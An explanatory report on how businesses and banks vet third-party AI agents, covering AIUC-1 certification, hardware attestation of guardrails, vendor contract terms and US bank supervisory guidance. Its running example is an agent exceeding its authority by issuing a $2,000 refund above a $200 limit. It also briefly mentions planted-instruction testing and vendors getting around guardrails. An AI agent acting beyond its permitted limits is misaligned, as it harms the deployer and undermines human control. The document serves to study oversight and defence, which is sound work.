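AIUC-1 is the certificate most relevant to an agent's behavior. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, describes tests for invented answers, leaked data, unsafe tool calls and planted instructions. The process typically takes four to eight weeks.

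Even this certificate may not cover the product a deployer uses. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, as the cybersecurity executive Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. The retailer would also have to ask whether the tests involved a payment tool. Unless the auditor tested the retailer's own settings, the certificate would provide no evidence about the $200 limit.

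There appears to be no complete public count of the agent vendors that hold each certificate, but at least six have announced AIUC-1 certification. One is Intercom, which sells customer-service agents. TechIntelPro reports that UiPath, which automates office work, is certified, and Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports the same of ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* lists the coding assistant Cursor, and CPA Practice Advisor (2026) lists Fieldguide, whose agents help auditors, and BlackLine, which sells financial software. Fieldguide also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

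Six is a small number in a market where most products in the AI Agent Index had no public information on outside testing. But the certificate is becoming easier to find and obtain. In July 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, began marking AIUC-1 holders in a registry of security assessments that companies use to compare suppliers (Lagonsin, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, 2026). In October AICPA and AIUC launched an offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

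The announcements cite from more than 1,000 test scenarios (Intercom) to more than 5,000 (ElevenLabs). A buyer can't tell from these counts how often the agent failed or whether the scenarios resembled the buyer's own work. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that certified companies receive an audit report with the evaluation results, as well as a website badge. A deployer should ask for the report.

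### When the vendor pays and the agent changes

A vendor that pays for its own audit can choose the auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Zeltser compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. AIUC also has an unusual number of roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Schellman, which describes itself as an independent assessor that gives no advice, says AIUC also helps the vendor fix its weaknesses before testing it.

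AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify strictly, because claims against certified agents would cost AIUC money. This argument is reasonable to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself. If another insurer carried the policy and AIUC earned a commission, a lenient certificate would cost AIUC much less. AICPA is an established professional body, but partnering with it doesn't by itself separate AIUC's roles.

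Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators, an industry levy or business customers could pay auditors instead. Two of the paper's co-authors work for AIUC, which would benefit if insurers took on this role. The researchers recommend no particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. For now, they propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and avoid depending heavily on any one client. Retailers that use the same vendor could also share the cost of an auditor that answered to them.

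Updates are a harder problem because even an honest audit, like an acceptance test, covers only one version of the agent. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. AIUC's quarterly tests help, but if the vendor rewrote the agent's instructions the day after a test, the new version could run untested for almost three months. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results.

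Brundage and colleagues propose replacing occasional audits with continuous assurance. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, examine major releases as they happen, and use software to watch for changes in the agent's behavior. A certificate would name the model version and settings it depends on, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade if any of them changed significantly.

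There is no agreed definition yet of a significant change. If every edit to the agent's instructions suspended the certificate, it would rarely be valid, but changing one sentence could let the agent refund $2,000. Jenkins and colleagues also list open questions about who should watch for changes after release, who may suspend approval, and what evidence should justify recertification. The retailer could do some of the checking itself by rerunning its refund cases whenever the vendor announced an update, whatever the certificate's status.

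### Proving which software ran

Hardware attestation could tell a customer about a change immediately. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

1. The vendor loads a program into the protected area. The system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the program. If the model runs there too, its weights can be part of this measurement.
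2. When the agent answers a request, the program computes a second hash from the request and the response.
3. The system signs a document containing both hashes, with a key that the vendor can't extract.
4. The customer checks the signature against a certificate from the chip maker or cloud company, compares the first hash with an approved value, and recalculates the second.

If everything matches, the customer knows that the approved program produced this response to this request. The customer can calculate the approved hash independently when the code is public. If the code is secret, an auditor could inspect it and publish the hash, so that customers would notice if the vendor ran anything else.

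Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Sahara AI, built a prototype to prove that a guardrail had run while keeping the agent itself private. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs and outputs for safety problems. The prototype used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. It detected every simulated attack, including 10 attempts to alter the guardrail's code and 100 to alter a response after the fact.

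The protected environment made the guardrails and responses 25% to 38% slower, and each signed document took another tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, or about $138 instead of $7.50 over a 30-day month. A busy retailer would need more servers, but the extra cost could still be small compared with a few mistaken refunds of $2,000.

A bigger limitation is that the proof shows only that the guardrail ran, and it may still have missed the problem. In the researchers' tests, the harmful-content guardrail caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A dishonest vendor could also study a guardrail's public code to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the method as proof of safety.

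The agent's model, GPT-5.1, and the model behind the harmful-content guardrail ran on other companies' servers. The proof covered the code that called these models but not the models themselves, so the customer had to trust those companies to run the right ones. The proof also didn't cover the agent's instructions, so a vendor could have rewritten them without changing the first hash. This version of attestation would be most useful to the retailer with a simple public guardrail, such as one that blocks any refund above $200.

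*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), from November, proposes a more ambitious design that also checks the agent. It compares the model, the tools and a hash of the hidden instructions with approved versions, and blocks the agent if any of them differ. The retailer could use the hash to detect changes to the vendor's instructions without reading them. So far the design has only been simulated, without signed hardware reports. It also doesn't recheck other agents that the request reaches later, so the outside billing agent in the retailer's case would go unchecked.

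Researchers are also working on verifiable inference, which ties a particular answer to a particular model. One method, SVIP, does this with evidence from the model itself instead of the hardware, according to *AI Identity* (2026). Mathematical proofs called zero-knowledge proofs could in principle do the same, but Jin and colleagues describe the computation they require as prohibitive.

As of December 2026, no commercial agent vendor appears to offer customers attestation of its agents, although cloud companies already rent out suitable hardware. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published a general architecture for attestation in 2023, but its formats for reporting the results were still drafts in May 2026, according to the references in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026). A vendor that rents its model from another company would also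 need that company to take part.

As a simpler measure, a vendor could already send customers a hash of its hidden instructions with every update. Without a protected processor, the retailer would have to trust the vendor to compute the hash from the instructions actually in use.

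## What contracts with agent vendors promise and disclaim

A deployer that cannot inspect an agent can ask the vendor to put its claims about how the agent works in the contract. A warranty is a promise that a product will meet a stated standard. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims, such as a copyright lawsuit. A liability cap limits the damages one party can recover from the other. Most deployers start from the vendor's standard terms, which usually make the deployer responsible for what the agent does.

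### What the standard terms provide

Docker sells tools for building and running software, including agents that can execute code and change files. Under Docker's (2026) agreement, updated in August, the customer is "solely responsible" for an agent's actions, as if the customer had performed them, even if the customer didn't authorize them and couldn't have foreseen them. Docker accepts no liability for anything an agent does autonomously. If an outsider sues Docker over something the customer's agent did, the customer must pay for the defense and any damages. *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*, a blog post by PromptArmor, which tracks vendor terms, quotes slightly different wording from Docker with much the same effect.

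The June 2026 terms from Splunk (2026), which sells software for monitoring computer systems, are more generous. The customer must configure and monitor the agent and must review and approve its actions. But Splunk accepts liability for losses arising directly from a material defect in its agent features, from its own gross negligence or willful misconduct, or from a breach of its express obligations. It also promises commercially reasonable efforts to make the features work as its documentation describes. It doesn't warrant that the output is accurate, and inaccuracy in another company's model doesn't count as a material defect. That last exclusion appears in the paragraph on indemnities, so a customer could argue that it doesn't limit Splunk's direct liability.

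OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for supervising agents, for what agents do on their behalf and for any transactions the agents make. OpenAI indemnifies its API and enterprise customers against claims that the output infringes somebody's intellectual property. The indemnity has six exceptions, including output that the customer modified or combined with another company's product, and it doesn't cover test versions. It wouldn't help the retailer with a mistaken refund, which isn't an intellectual property claim.

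Anthropic's commercial terms limit total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither side can recover indirect losses such as lost profits, according to *Limitation of Liability Cap* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Docker also caps liability at 12 months of fees for the relevant service.

Vendors also keep the right to change their terms or suspend access. Docker can amend its agreement by posting new terms on its website with an effective date. Anthropic can suspend access without liability if it identifies a security or compliance problem, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

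If the retailer's vendor used Docker's wording, the retailer would have no contractual claim for the $2,000, whatever caused the refund. Under Splunk's wording, the cause would matter. If the vendor accidentally deleted the refund limit from the agent's instructions, the retailer could call that a material defect. If a new model from another company misread the limit, the vendor would cite the exclusion for third-party models. If the retailer switched off an approval step, it would bear the loss. The retailer would have to show which of these happened, without access to the instructions or the model.

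A 12-month cap matters more when an error repeats. *AI Insurance Gap*, by the US law firm Honigman, gives the example of a company that pays $100,000 a year and can recover at most $100,000. If the retailer paid that much and its agent issued 100 refunds of $2,000 before anybody noticed, the refunds would total $200,000, twice the cap. The vendor might also argue that some of the losses were indirect. *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the British law firm Clifford Chance, notes that standard contracts exclude many of the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause, such as lost profits, lost data and business disruption.

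Vendors have a reasonable argument for these terms. The customer decides which systems an agent can reach, and the possible loss depends more on that choice than on the subscription price. Docker's customers, for example, set the file paths and network addresses open to the agent. A vendor that charged a flower shop and a bank the same fee couldn't accept unlimited liability to both. The argument is much weaker when the vendor's own change causes the loss, but Docker's clause doesn't treat that case differently.

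Third parties' terms can add to the deployer's liability. PromptArmor quotes Chase bank's website terms, under which anyone who uses an agent on the site is responsible for its errors, even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". A deployer whose agent visits other companies' sites may therefore owe duties to businesses it has never negotiated with.

### What the contract statistics measure

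The most widely quoted figures on AI contracts come from TermScout, a company that reviews and certifies contracts. Olga Mack, a lawyer who had access to its data, published them in two articles, *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts* (2025) and *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*. They compare AI vendors' contracts with those for online software in general:

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Online software generally |
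|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Indemnifies the customer against third-party intellectual property claims | 33% | 58% |
| Claims rights to use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

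The 17% figure applies to both the documentation warranty, where the comparison figure is 42%, and the commitment on legal compliance, where it is 36%. Later accounts therefore disagree about which term the 17% refers to, but either version is correct if it uses the matching comparison figure.

Eighty-eight percent of AI vendors cap their liability, a figure that includes caps of any size. *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring and Sevener, 2025) adds that vendors often limit damages to monthly subscription fees, but later describes typical caps as annual fees or a modest multiple. *AI Vendor Contract Negotiation* (Sneider, 2026) cites Loring and Sevener's law firm for the claim that 88% of vendors cap liability at one month's fees. Neither of Mack's articles contains a one-month figure.

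Other evidence suggests that the cap is usually a year's fees. Honigman says most AI vendor agreements cap liability at 12 months of fees, and a slide in TermScout's *Contract AI Fundamentals* (2023) listed the same cap for Amazon Web Services and OpenAI in April 2023. A retailer that relied on the one-month figure would underestimate its maximum recovery by a factor of 12.

TermScout's percentages are still only a rough guide. Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts or name the vendors, and describes the AI group as a sampling. The figures also predate the agent clauses that Docker and Splunk now use. By March 2026 Mack was TermScout's chief executive, according to the author note in *From Boilerplate to Architecture* (2026), so the main person interpreting the data now has a commercial interest in it. The percentages also may not reflect negotiated deals, because TermScout's *Contract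 Clause Database* describes reviews of vendors' online agreements. It advises customers to check their own order documents, where many of the individual terms appear.

Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed agreements for technology services and development, signed since the start of 2023, and found that terms specific to AI were rare. Companies usually file only contracts that matter to investors, and many of these deals may have had little to do with AI, so the search can't show how often buyers of agents obtain special terms. But it does suggest that even well-advised companies often haven't asked for them.

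### The clauses that buyers seek

A small retailer on a standard subscription may have no chance to negotiate. Clifford Chance thinks customers can realistically get better terms mainly when the agent is expensive or custom-built, or when they already spend heavily with the vendor. Much of the published advice assumes the buyer has that kind of leverage. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), for example, is written for companies that hire a firm to build agents inside their own systems. Those companies can expect more access than customers of a hosted product.

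The retailer would start by attaching its refund policy to the contract, which would need to forbid any refund above $200 without a manager's recorded approval. A warranty that the agent matches its documentation wouldn't be enough, because the documentation describes the vendor's product and doesn't include the retailer's $200 limit. With the limit in the contract, a $2,000 refund with no approval on file would prove a breach, and the retailer wouldn't have to explain why the agent made it.

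Vendors object to such promises because models are probabilistic and constantly changing, as Mack notes. Mayer Brown suggests acceptance tests with statistical thresholds, measured on an agreed set of cases. But one bad refund wouldn't breach a promise of 99% compliance, and the retailer would need hundreds of test runs to show that the agent had fallen below the threshold. The vendor could instead guarantee that its payment tool rejects any refund above $200, a limit that ordinary code can enforce, and accept a statistical target for matters of judgment, such as whether a sofa counts as damaged.

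A firm limit may also help the buyer negotiate more compensation. A lawyer quoted by Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, argues that suppliers who agree to "red lines" on high-risk uses of AI may have to accept greater liability for crossing them.

The retailer would also want to know when the agent changes. A notice clause might require the vendor to give 30 days' warning before switching models or rewriting the agent's instructions, and a version freeze would keep the old version running until the retailer had tested the new one. If the log showed a new version number on the day of the sofa refund and the vendor had given no notice, the retailer could prove a breach even if it never learned whether the change caused the refund. Mayer Brown recommends that both sides review material changes to models, prompts, permissions and escalation rules, and agree on who can reverse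 them.

A vendor that runs one version for all its customers can't easily freeze it for one of them. It may also need to fix a security flaw within hours, and its model provider may retire the old model. A workable clause would allow emergency fixes with immediate notice and require advance notice of the vendor's other changes. For changes by the model provider, the vendor could promise to pass on any notice it receives and to run the agreed tests regularly.

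Access to logs makes most of the other clauses enforceable. Mayer Brown's list of useful records includes the agent's decisions and tool calls, its prompts and system instructions, the model version, and test results. The firm advises specifying the format of the records and how long the vendor must keep them, with access continuing for a reasonable period after the contract ends. After the $2,000 refund, the retailer could use these records to check whether the agent had looked up the limit, whether it had requested approval, and what the payment tool had returned. If a log were missing, the retailer could easily prove that the vendor had breached the contract.

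Vendors have reason to resist full disclosure, since hidden instructions can contain trade secrets and detailed logs cost money to store. They could routinely hand over the record of actions and version numbers, but release the instructions only to an independent reviewer after an incident.

That reviewer would need an audit right. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends a right to audit a vendor's security and data handling, and a requirement that the vendor explain how its system arrives at outputs. The retailer would benefit more from a right to have an auditor examine a particular agent's instructions and change records. The auditor could find, for instance, that the vendor had broken a promise by telling the agent to settle complaints in one conversation. A vendor with thousands of customers can't host an audit for each one. Limiting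 audits to serious incidents, with the vendor paying if the auditor finds a breach, would solve much of that problem.

Standard terms on incident notice tend to cover security breaches. Docker, for instance, promises to report confirmed breaches without undue delay, and within 24 hours where possible if customer data is involved. A mistaken refund isn't a security breach, so the vendor wouldn't have to report it under such terms. The retailer would want the definition of an incident to include unauthorized payments and faults the vendor had already found at other customers. If five other shops had reported excessive refunds on Monday and the vendor told the retailer only on Friday, the vendor's support tickets would prove the delay. Vendors worry that every notice could become evidence in a lawsuit, and that a broad definition would require them to report trivial errors. They also can't recognize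 a policy breach unless the customer has given them the policy. A reporting threshold, such as any unauthorized payment above $500, would make the duty narrower and easier to follow.

Clifford Chance warns that customers without explicit rights may be unable to suspend or override an agent in real time. Splunk's terms let Splunk suspend a customer's use immediately if it suspects a breach or potential harm, but customers also need their own way to stop the agent. The retailer might require a control that stops the agent within five minutes. If it used the control at 9:00 and the agent issued another refund at 9:40, the retailer could prove the breach with the two time stamps. The vendor could fairly object that an abrupt stop might leave a transaction half finished, so the clause should specify what happens to work in progress.

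The retailer's contract is with the vendor, which can blame the model provider. A flow-down clause requires the vendor to impose the same duties on its subcontractors. National Law Review adds that the vendor should accept responsibility for what its subcontractors do, since it chose them and is best placed to check them. Accepting responsibility matters more than the flow-down clause in the sofa case, because the retailer would only have to show that the agent exceeded the limit. The vendor would have to work out with its model provider whose component had failed.

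This is probably the hardest clause for a small vendor to accept. If its model provider caps liability at 12 months of fees, the vendor would have to cover any larger loss itself, and a large provider is unlikely to change its terms for one vendor. Mayer Brown notes that AI providers' indemnities are typically narrow and subject to many conditions, so the parties have to decide who will absorb or insure the losses they don't cover.

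Finally, the retailer needs a right to end the contract early. National Law Review recommends a right to terminate after safety or compliance failures, or when model changes make the product less useful. It also recommends requiring the vendor to help with the move to a replacement. Docker's standard terms allow termination for a material breach that the other side hasn't fixed within 30 days, and otherwise make fees non-refundable. Under those terms, an agent that overpaid once might behave well for the next month, leaving the retailer committed for the rest of the year. The contract could instead allow termination after, say, three unauthorized refunds in a quarter, which the retailer could prove from its own accounts. It should also require the vendor to return the chat histories and logs, since the retailer may need them for a later dispute. Vendors resist because they plan around a full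 year's revenue, and a customer could use a minor failure as an excuse to leave.

Even if the retailer proves a breach, it may recover little money. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) suggests keeping ordinary defects under the general liability cap, with a fix as the first remedy, and setting higher caps for particular risks such as breaches of confidentiality. The retailer would want unauthorized payments to be one of those risks. Mayer Brown's general principle is that the party able to make a decision should bear more of the risk of its consequences. By that standard, the vendor would pay if it removed the refund limit, and the retailer would pay if it had typed $2,000 instead of $200 in the settings. Mayer Brown concedes that the principle is hard to apply when several companies contribute to one failure.

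### What public buyers require

Governments buy enough software to insist on terms that a retailer couldn't get. In its 2025 agreement for business customers, OpenAI says it won't use their content to develop or improve its services unless they agree. In the version for US federal agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft, OpenAI also explicitly promises not to train models on the content or use it for commercial advantage, except for work done solely for that customer.

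Federal rules on what agencies should request are also changing. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain basic documents from suppliers of language models, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model, and to make sure users could report problems. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing terms for many agencies, published a draft AI clause for comment. The clause would have barred suppliers from training on government data and made them responsible for the companies whose models their products use. It would also have required suppliers to license their systems for any lawful government purpose, which would have prevented them from setting their own limits on use.

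The European Union has model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025, with a full set for systems the AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter set for others. The clauses cover risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and the buyer's right to audit, so they would give a public body several of the rights the retailer wants. They are voluntary and leave liability, payment and intellectual property to the rest of the contract, so a city could adopt them in full and still face a 12-month cap.

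### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the US government, the country's largest buyer, and Anthropic, one of its main AI vendors, over who had a say in how Claude was used showed the limits of bargaining power. Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems.

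Each side had a serious argument. The Pentagon said that it would obey the law and that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Commanders who plan around a tool need to know it will work when they use it, and elected officials answer for military operations in a way that a vendor doesn't. Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a human, and that AI could allow surveillance on a scale that existing law hadn't anticipated. A vendor often knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. Anthropic had also stated its limits on use openly, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another company.

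Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had issued them under two different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

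The appeals court's reasoning also applies to the retailer, since neither buyer can fully check what a vendor's updates change. In a military system, a change at the wrong moment could kill people, so the government's concern holds even without proof that Anthropic intended harm. But nearly every model supplier has the same kind of influence. If that influence alone justified a designation, the government could designate almost any AI vendor it disagreed with. Anthropic had said in a March court filing that it had no remote off switch and couldn't alter a model already running in the military's systems.

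The dispute involved control over both model updates and permitted uses, which a contract can treat separately. A version freeze that requires the buyer's approval for each update would reduce the risk that a vendor changes a model during an operation, but it would not determine which uses the vendor permits. An unrestricted license would leave the buyer just as dependent on the vendor's updates. A model may also refuse some tasks that the contract allows because of its training, so a buyer that needs a particular use has to test for it before relying on the product.

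On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). As of mid-November, the ruling against the company still stood.

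## Third-party risk management in banks and other regulated firms

Third-party risk management is how a firm selects, contracts with, monitors and stops using outside suppliers. Any company can do this, but banks' processes are unusually developed because supervisors examine them. Under the Federal Reserve's 2023 *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, a bank has the same duty to operate safely and obey the law whether it does the work itself or hires somebody else.

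Suppose a bank uses a vendor's agent to handle disputed card payments and lets it refund up to $200 without a manager's approval. Like the retailer, the bank can't see why the agent made a particular refund. But because banks are regulated, it may also have to show an examiner how it chose the agent, what it knew about it, and what it would do if the agent failed.

### From planning to exit

US bank regulators divide a supplier relationship into planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring, and termination, according to Reg Report's *Guidance for risk management in third-party relationships issued by agencies* (2023). Using a supplier's AI agent adds work at every stage.

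Planning usually starts when a department wants to buy something, but a vendor can add an agent to software the bank already licenses, with no purchase to alert the risk team. The bank therefore also needs to require a review before an administrator turns on any new feature that can take actions. It can also ask its current vendors to announce such features in advance and deliver them switched off.

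The bank's inventory has to list agents as well as suppliers, because one supplier may provide both a harmless drafting assistant and an agent that moves money. A useful entry would record the product that includes the agent, the vendor and model provider, the systems the agent can reach, the actions it can take, the version last tested, and the employee accountable for it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a 2026 opinion piece, argues that the usual committee, policy and list of approved tools can give a false sense of security. A bank may still not know which browser extensions and personal AI accounts its employees use. The piece also asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first".

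The bank then has to decide how much scrutiny each agent needs. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework on AI for its examiners. The OCC (2026) suggests rating a system by the consequences of failure and how freely it can act, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists other factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision and how sensitive the data is.

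In due diligence, a bank normally checks a supplier's finances, legal compliance, security and incident reporting. For an AI agent, it should also run its own policy tests and find out which companies the vendor depends on. It should ask which model the agent uses, whether the vendor can replace that model without asking the bank, how the vendor tests a new model before putting it into service, and which outside agents might receive customer data.

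It is less clear how far down the supply chain a bank should look. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (May 2026), written with three other trade groups, proposes that a bank assess how well its vendor manages subcontractors, without vetting or auditing each subcontractor itself. Banks sometimes face legal obstacles even to asking for a vendor's contracts with its suppliers. The proposal is sensible for most subcontractors, but a model provider can suddenly change the agent's behavior. The bank can partly compensate by rerunning its refund tests, which would catch a large drop in performance whichever company caused it.

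During contract negotiation, the bank seeks terms such as notice of changes, access to logs and a way to stop the agent. It also has to decide what to do if the vendor refuses. For example, if the vendor won't promise notice of model changes, the bank might still sign but lower the agent's refund limit from $200 to $50. A senior manager should accept the remaining risk in writing, so that the decision isn't left to whoever wanted the software.

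Monitoring changes the most. If a vendor updates its agent every month and the bank reviews it once a year, eleven of the twelve versions go unreviewed. The OCC's framework suggests reassessing a system when it changes materially, as Morrison Foerster notes. A bank could put that into practice with a list of events and responses:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor announces a new model or new instructions | Rerun the policy tests, before the change if the vendor allows it |
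| The agent gains a tool or a source of data | Repeat the risk rating, and keep the new access off until it is finished |
| An action no longer needs human approval | Treat the agent as a new deployment |
| The vendor changes model provider or connects an outside agent | Repeat due diligence on the vendor's suppliers, then rerun the tests |
| Refunds or complaints rise with no announced change | Lower the agent's limits while the vendor investigates |
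| A year passes without any of these | Review the agent anyway |

The responses must take little enough work to be practical. A bank with 60 agents that each change monthly would face 720 changes a year, far too many for a committee to review. Software can rerun the tests and send people only the failures and any new powers an agent has gained.

To terminate an agent, a bank needs a plan for doing the work without it. If the agent handles 2,000 disputes a day and a trained employee can handle 40, the bank would need 50 employees to replace it. It couldn't let disputes pile up while it looked for another vendor, because US rules generally give a bank 10 business days to investigate a reported error on a debit card, or longer if it provisionally credits the customer's account. Moving to another vendor might not help if both agents run on the same faulty model. Because the bank wrote its test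 cases from its own policy, it can keep them and use them to compare replacements.

The Consumer Bankers Association and its partners call such preparations "circuit breakers". They include ways to detect a decline in service, isolate the system, and switch to another provider or to manual work. The groups argue that a bank with tested circuit breakers and an incomplete file on its vendor manages risk better than one with an extensive file but no plan. This argument is persuasive for outages, which everybody notices. But an agent that approves slightly too many refunds might not trip a circuit breaker for months, so the bank still needs to test the agent before deploying it and check samples of its decisions.

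### What US supervisors expect

Two sets of US guidance could apply to the bank's agent, one on models and one on suppliers. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 model risk guidance with a text the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, such as a credit score.

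The section on vendor products in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers models that banks can't fully inspect. A vendor may withhold code, data or methodology that a bank would have if it had built the model itself, but the guidance still applies the principles of model risk management. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and checking over time that it remains accurate and suitable. The bank may validate the model itself or hire someone else to do it. If it has the model customized, it should document and evaluate the changes.

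A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that banks should use their own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. Banks therefore still have to control their AI agents, but they have no detailed interagency guidance on how to validate them.

As a result, the guidance may cover only part of what happens when an agent uses a conventional model. If an agent refunds a customer based on a vendor's statistical estimate of the chance that a disputed payment was fraudulent, the guidance covers the estimate but not the decision to refund, even though the agent moves the money.

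A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that the guidance relies on methods, such as comparing a model's estimates with later outcomes, that don't transfer easily to an agent that holds conversations and chooses tools. American Banker's contributor agrees that applying the old framework rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Examiners can still ask a bank how it tests its agents and who independently challenges the results.

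The guidance is not very demanding, even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC wrote that the regulators would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI. That request doesn't seem to have appeared. The OCC's list *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to December 2, has no entry for it, though it includes the other joint proposals on supplier risk.

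The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, and is mainly meant for generative and agentic systems. Its 16 components include third-party and vendor risk. It imposes no new requirements, and much of it describes what a bank "may" do, but it gives banks a good idea of what examiners might ask. The OCC issued it without the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, so it doesn't directly guide the examiners of state-chartered banks.

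The 2023 guidance on third parties has no comparable exclusion for AI. It applies to the bank's agent because a supplier provides the agent. According to Reg Report, Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor, said in 2023 that she could not support the guidance, and pointed to the practical tools that had accompanied the Federal Reserve's earlier guidance. Bowman has since become the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision.

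On September 11, 2026, the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed a replacement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), it has four components:

1. Identify and assess the risks.
2. Oversee them in proportion to their significance.
3. Make informed decisions about the risks that remain.
4. Set up appropriate governance.

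The agencies have moved the comment deadline from November 16 to December 16, and they plan to rescind the 2023 guidance only once its replacement is final (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). Both the 2023 guidance and the proposed replacement are non-binding.

Under the 2023 guidance, banks should list all their third-party relationships. Under the proposal, a list "may be useful", but a bank could leave out many low-risk suppliers, such as those that help with clerical tasks. This would spare banks a lot of pointless record-keeping. But a supplier of clerical software can become risky as soon as it adds an agent that reads customer files and sends email. A bank that left such a supplier off its list would need another way to notice the change, such as a separate inventory of AI systems.

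The proposal would also replace the category of "critical activities", for which the 2023 guidance expects stricter oversight, with a focus on "higher-risk" relationships. Morrison Foerster describes these as relationships whose disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or materially harm the bank's finances. That definition suits a supplier whose systems might go down, but the bank's agent could cause harm while running normally. A bank should count a month of wrong refunds as a potential harm even if the service is never interrupted.

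Under the proposal, examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. The proposal recognizes that a young supplier may lack a long track record, refuse site visits or be unable to share some information, and that other factors may make up for this. For the bank with the refund agent, those factors might include a hard limit in its own payment system and several months of supervised trials. The bank can defend its judgment more easily if it wrote down its reasons before the agent made a mistake.

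### Information that suppliers will not give

The trade groups' report came out of a roundtable that included JPMorgan Chase, Capital One, Anthropic, and current and former regulators. Participants' remarks were not for attribution, and attending did not imply agreement with the report. The Consumer Bankers Association wrote it with a trade group for community banks, another for financial technology companies, and an industry initiative that develops standards for those companies and their partner banks. The groups' members would benefit from lighter examinations, but the problem the groups describe is real.

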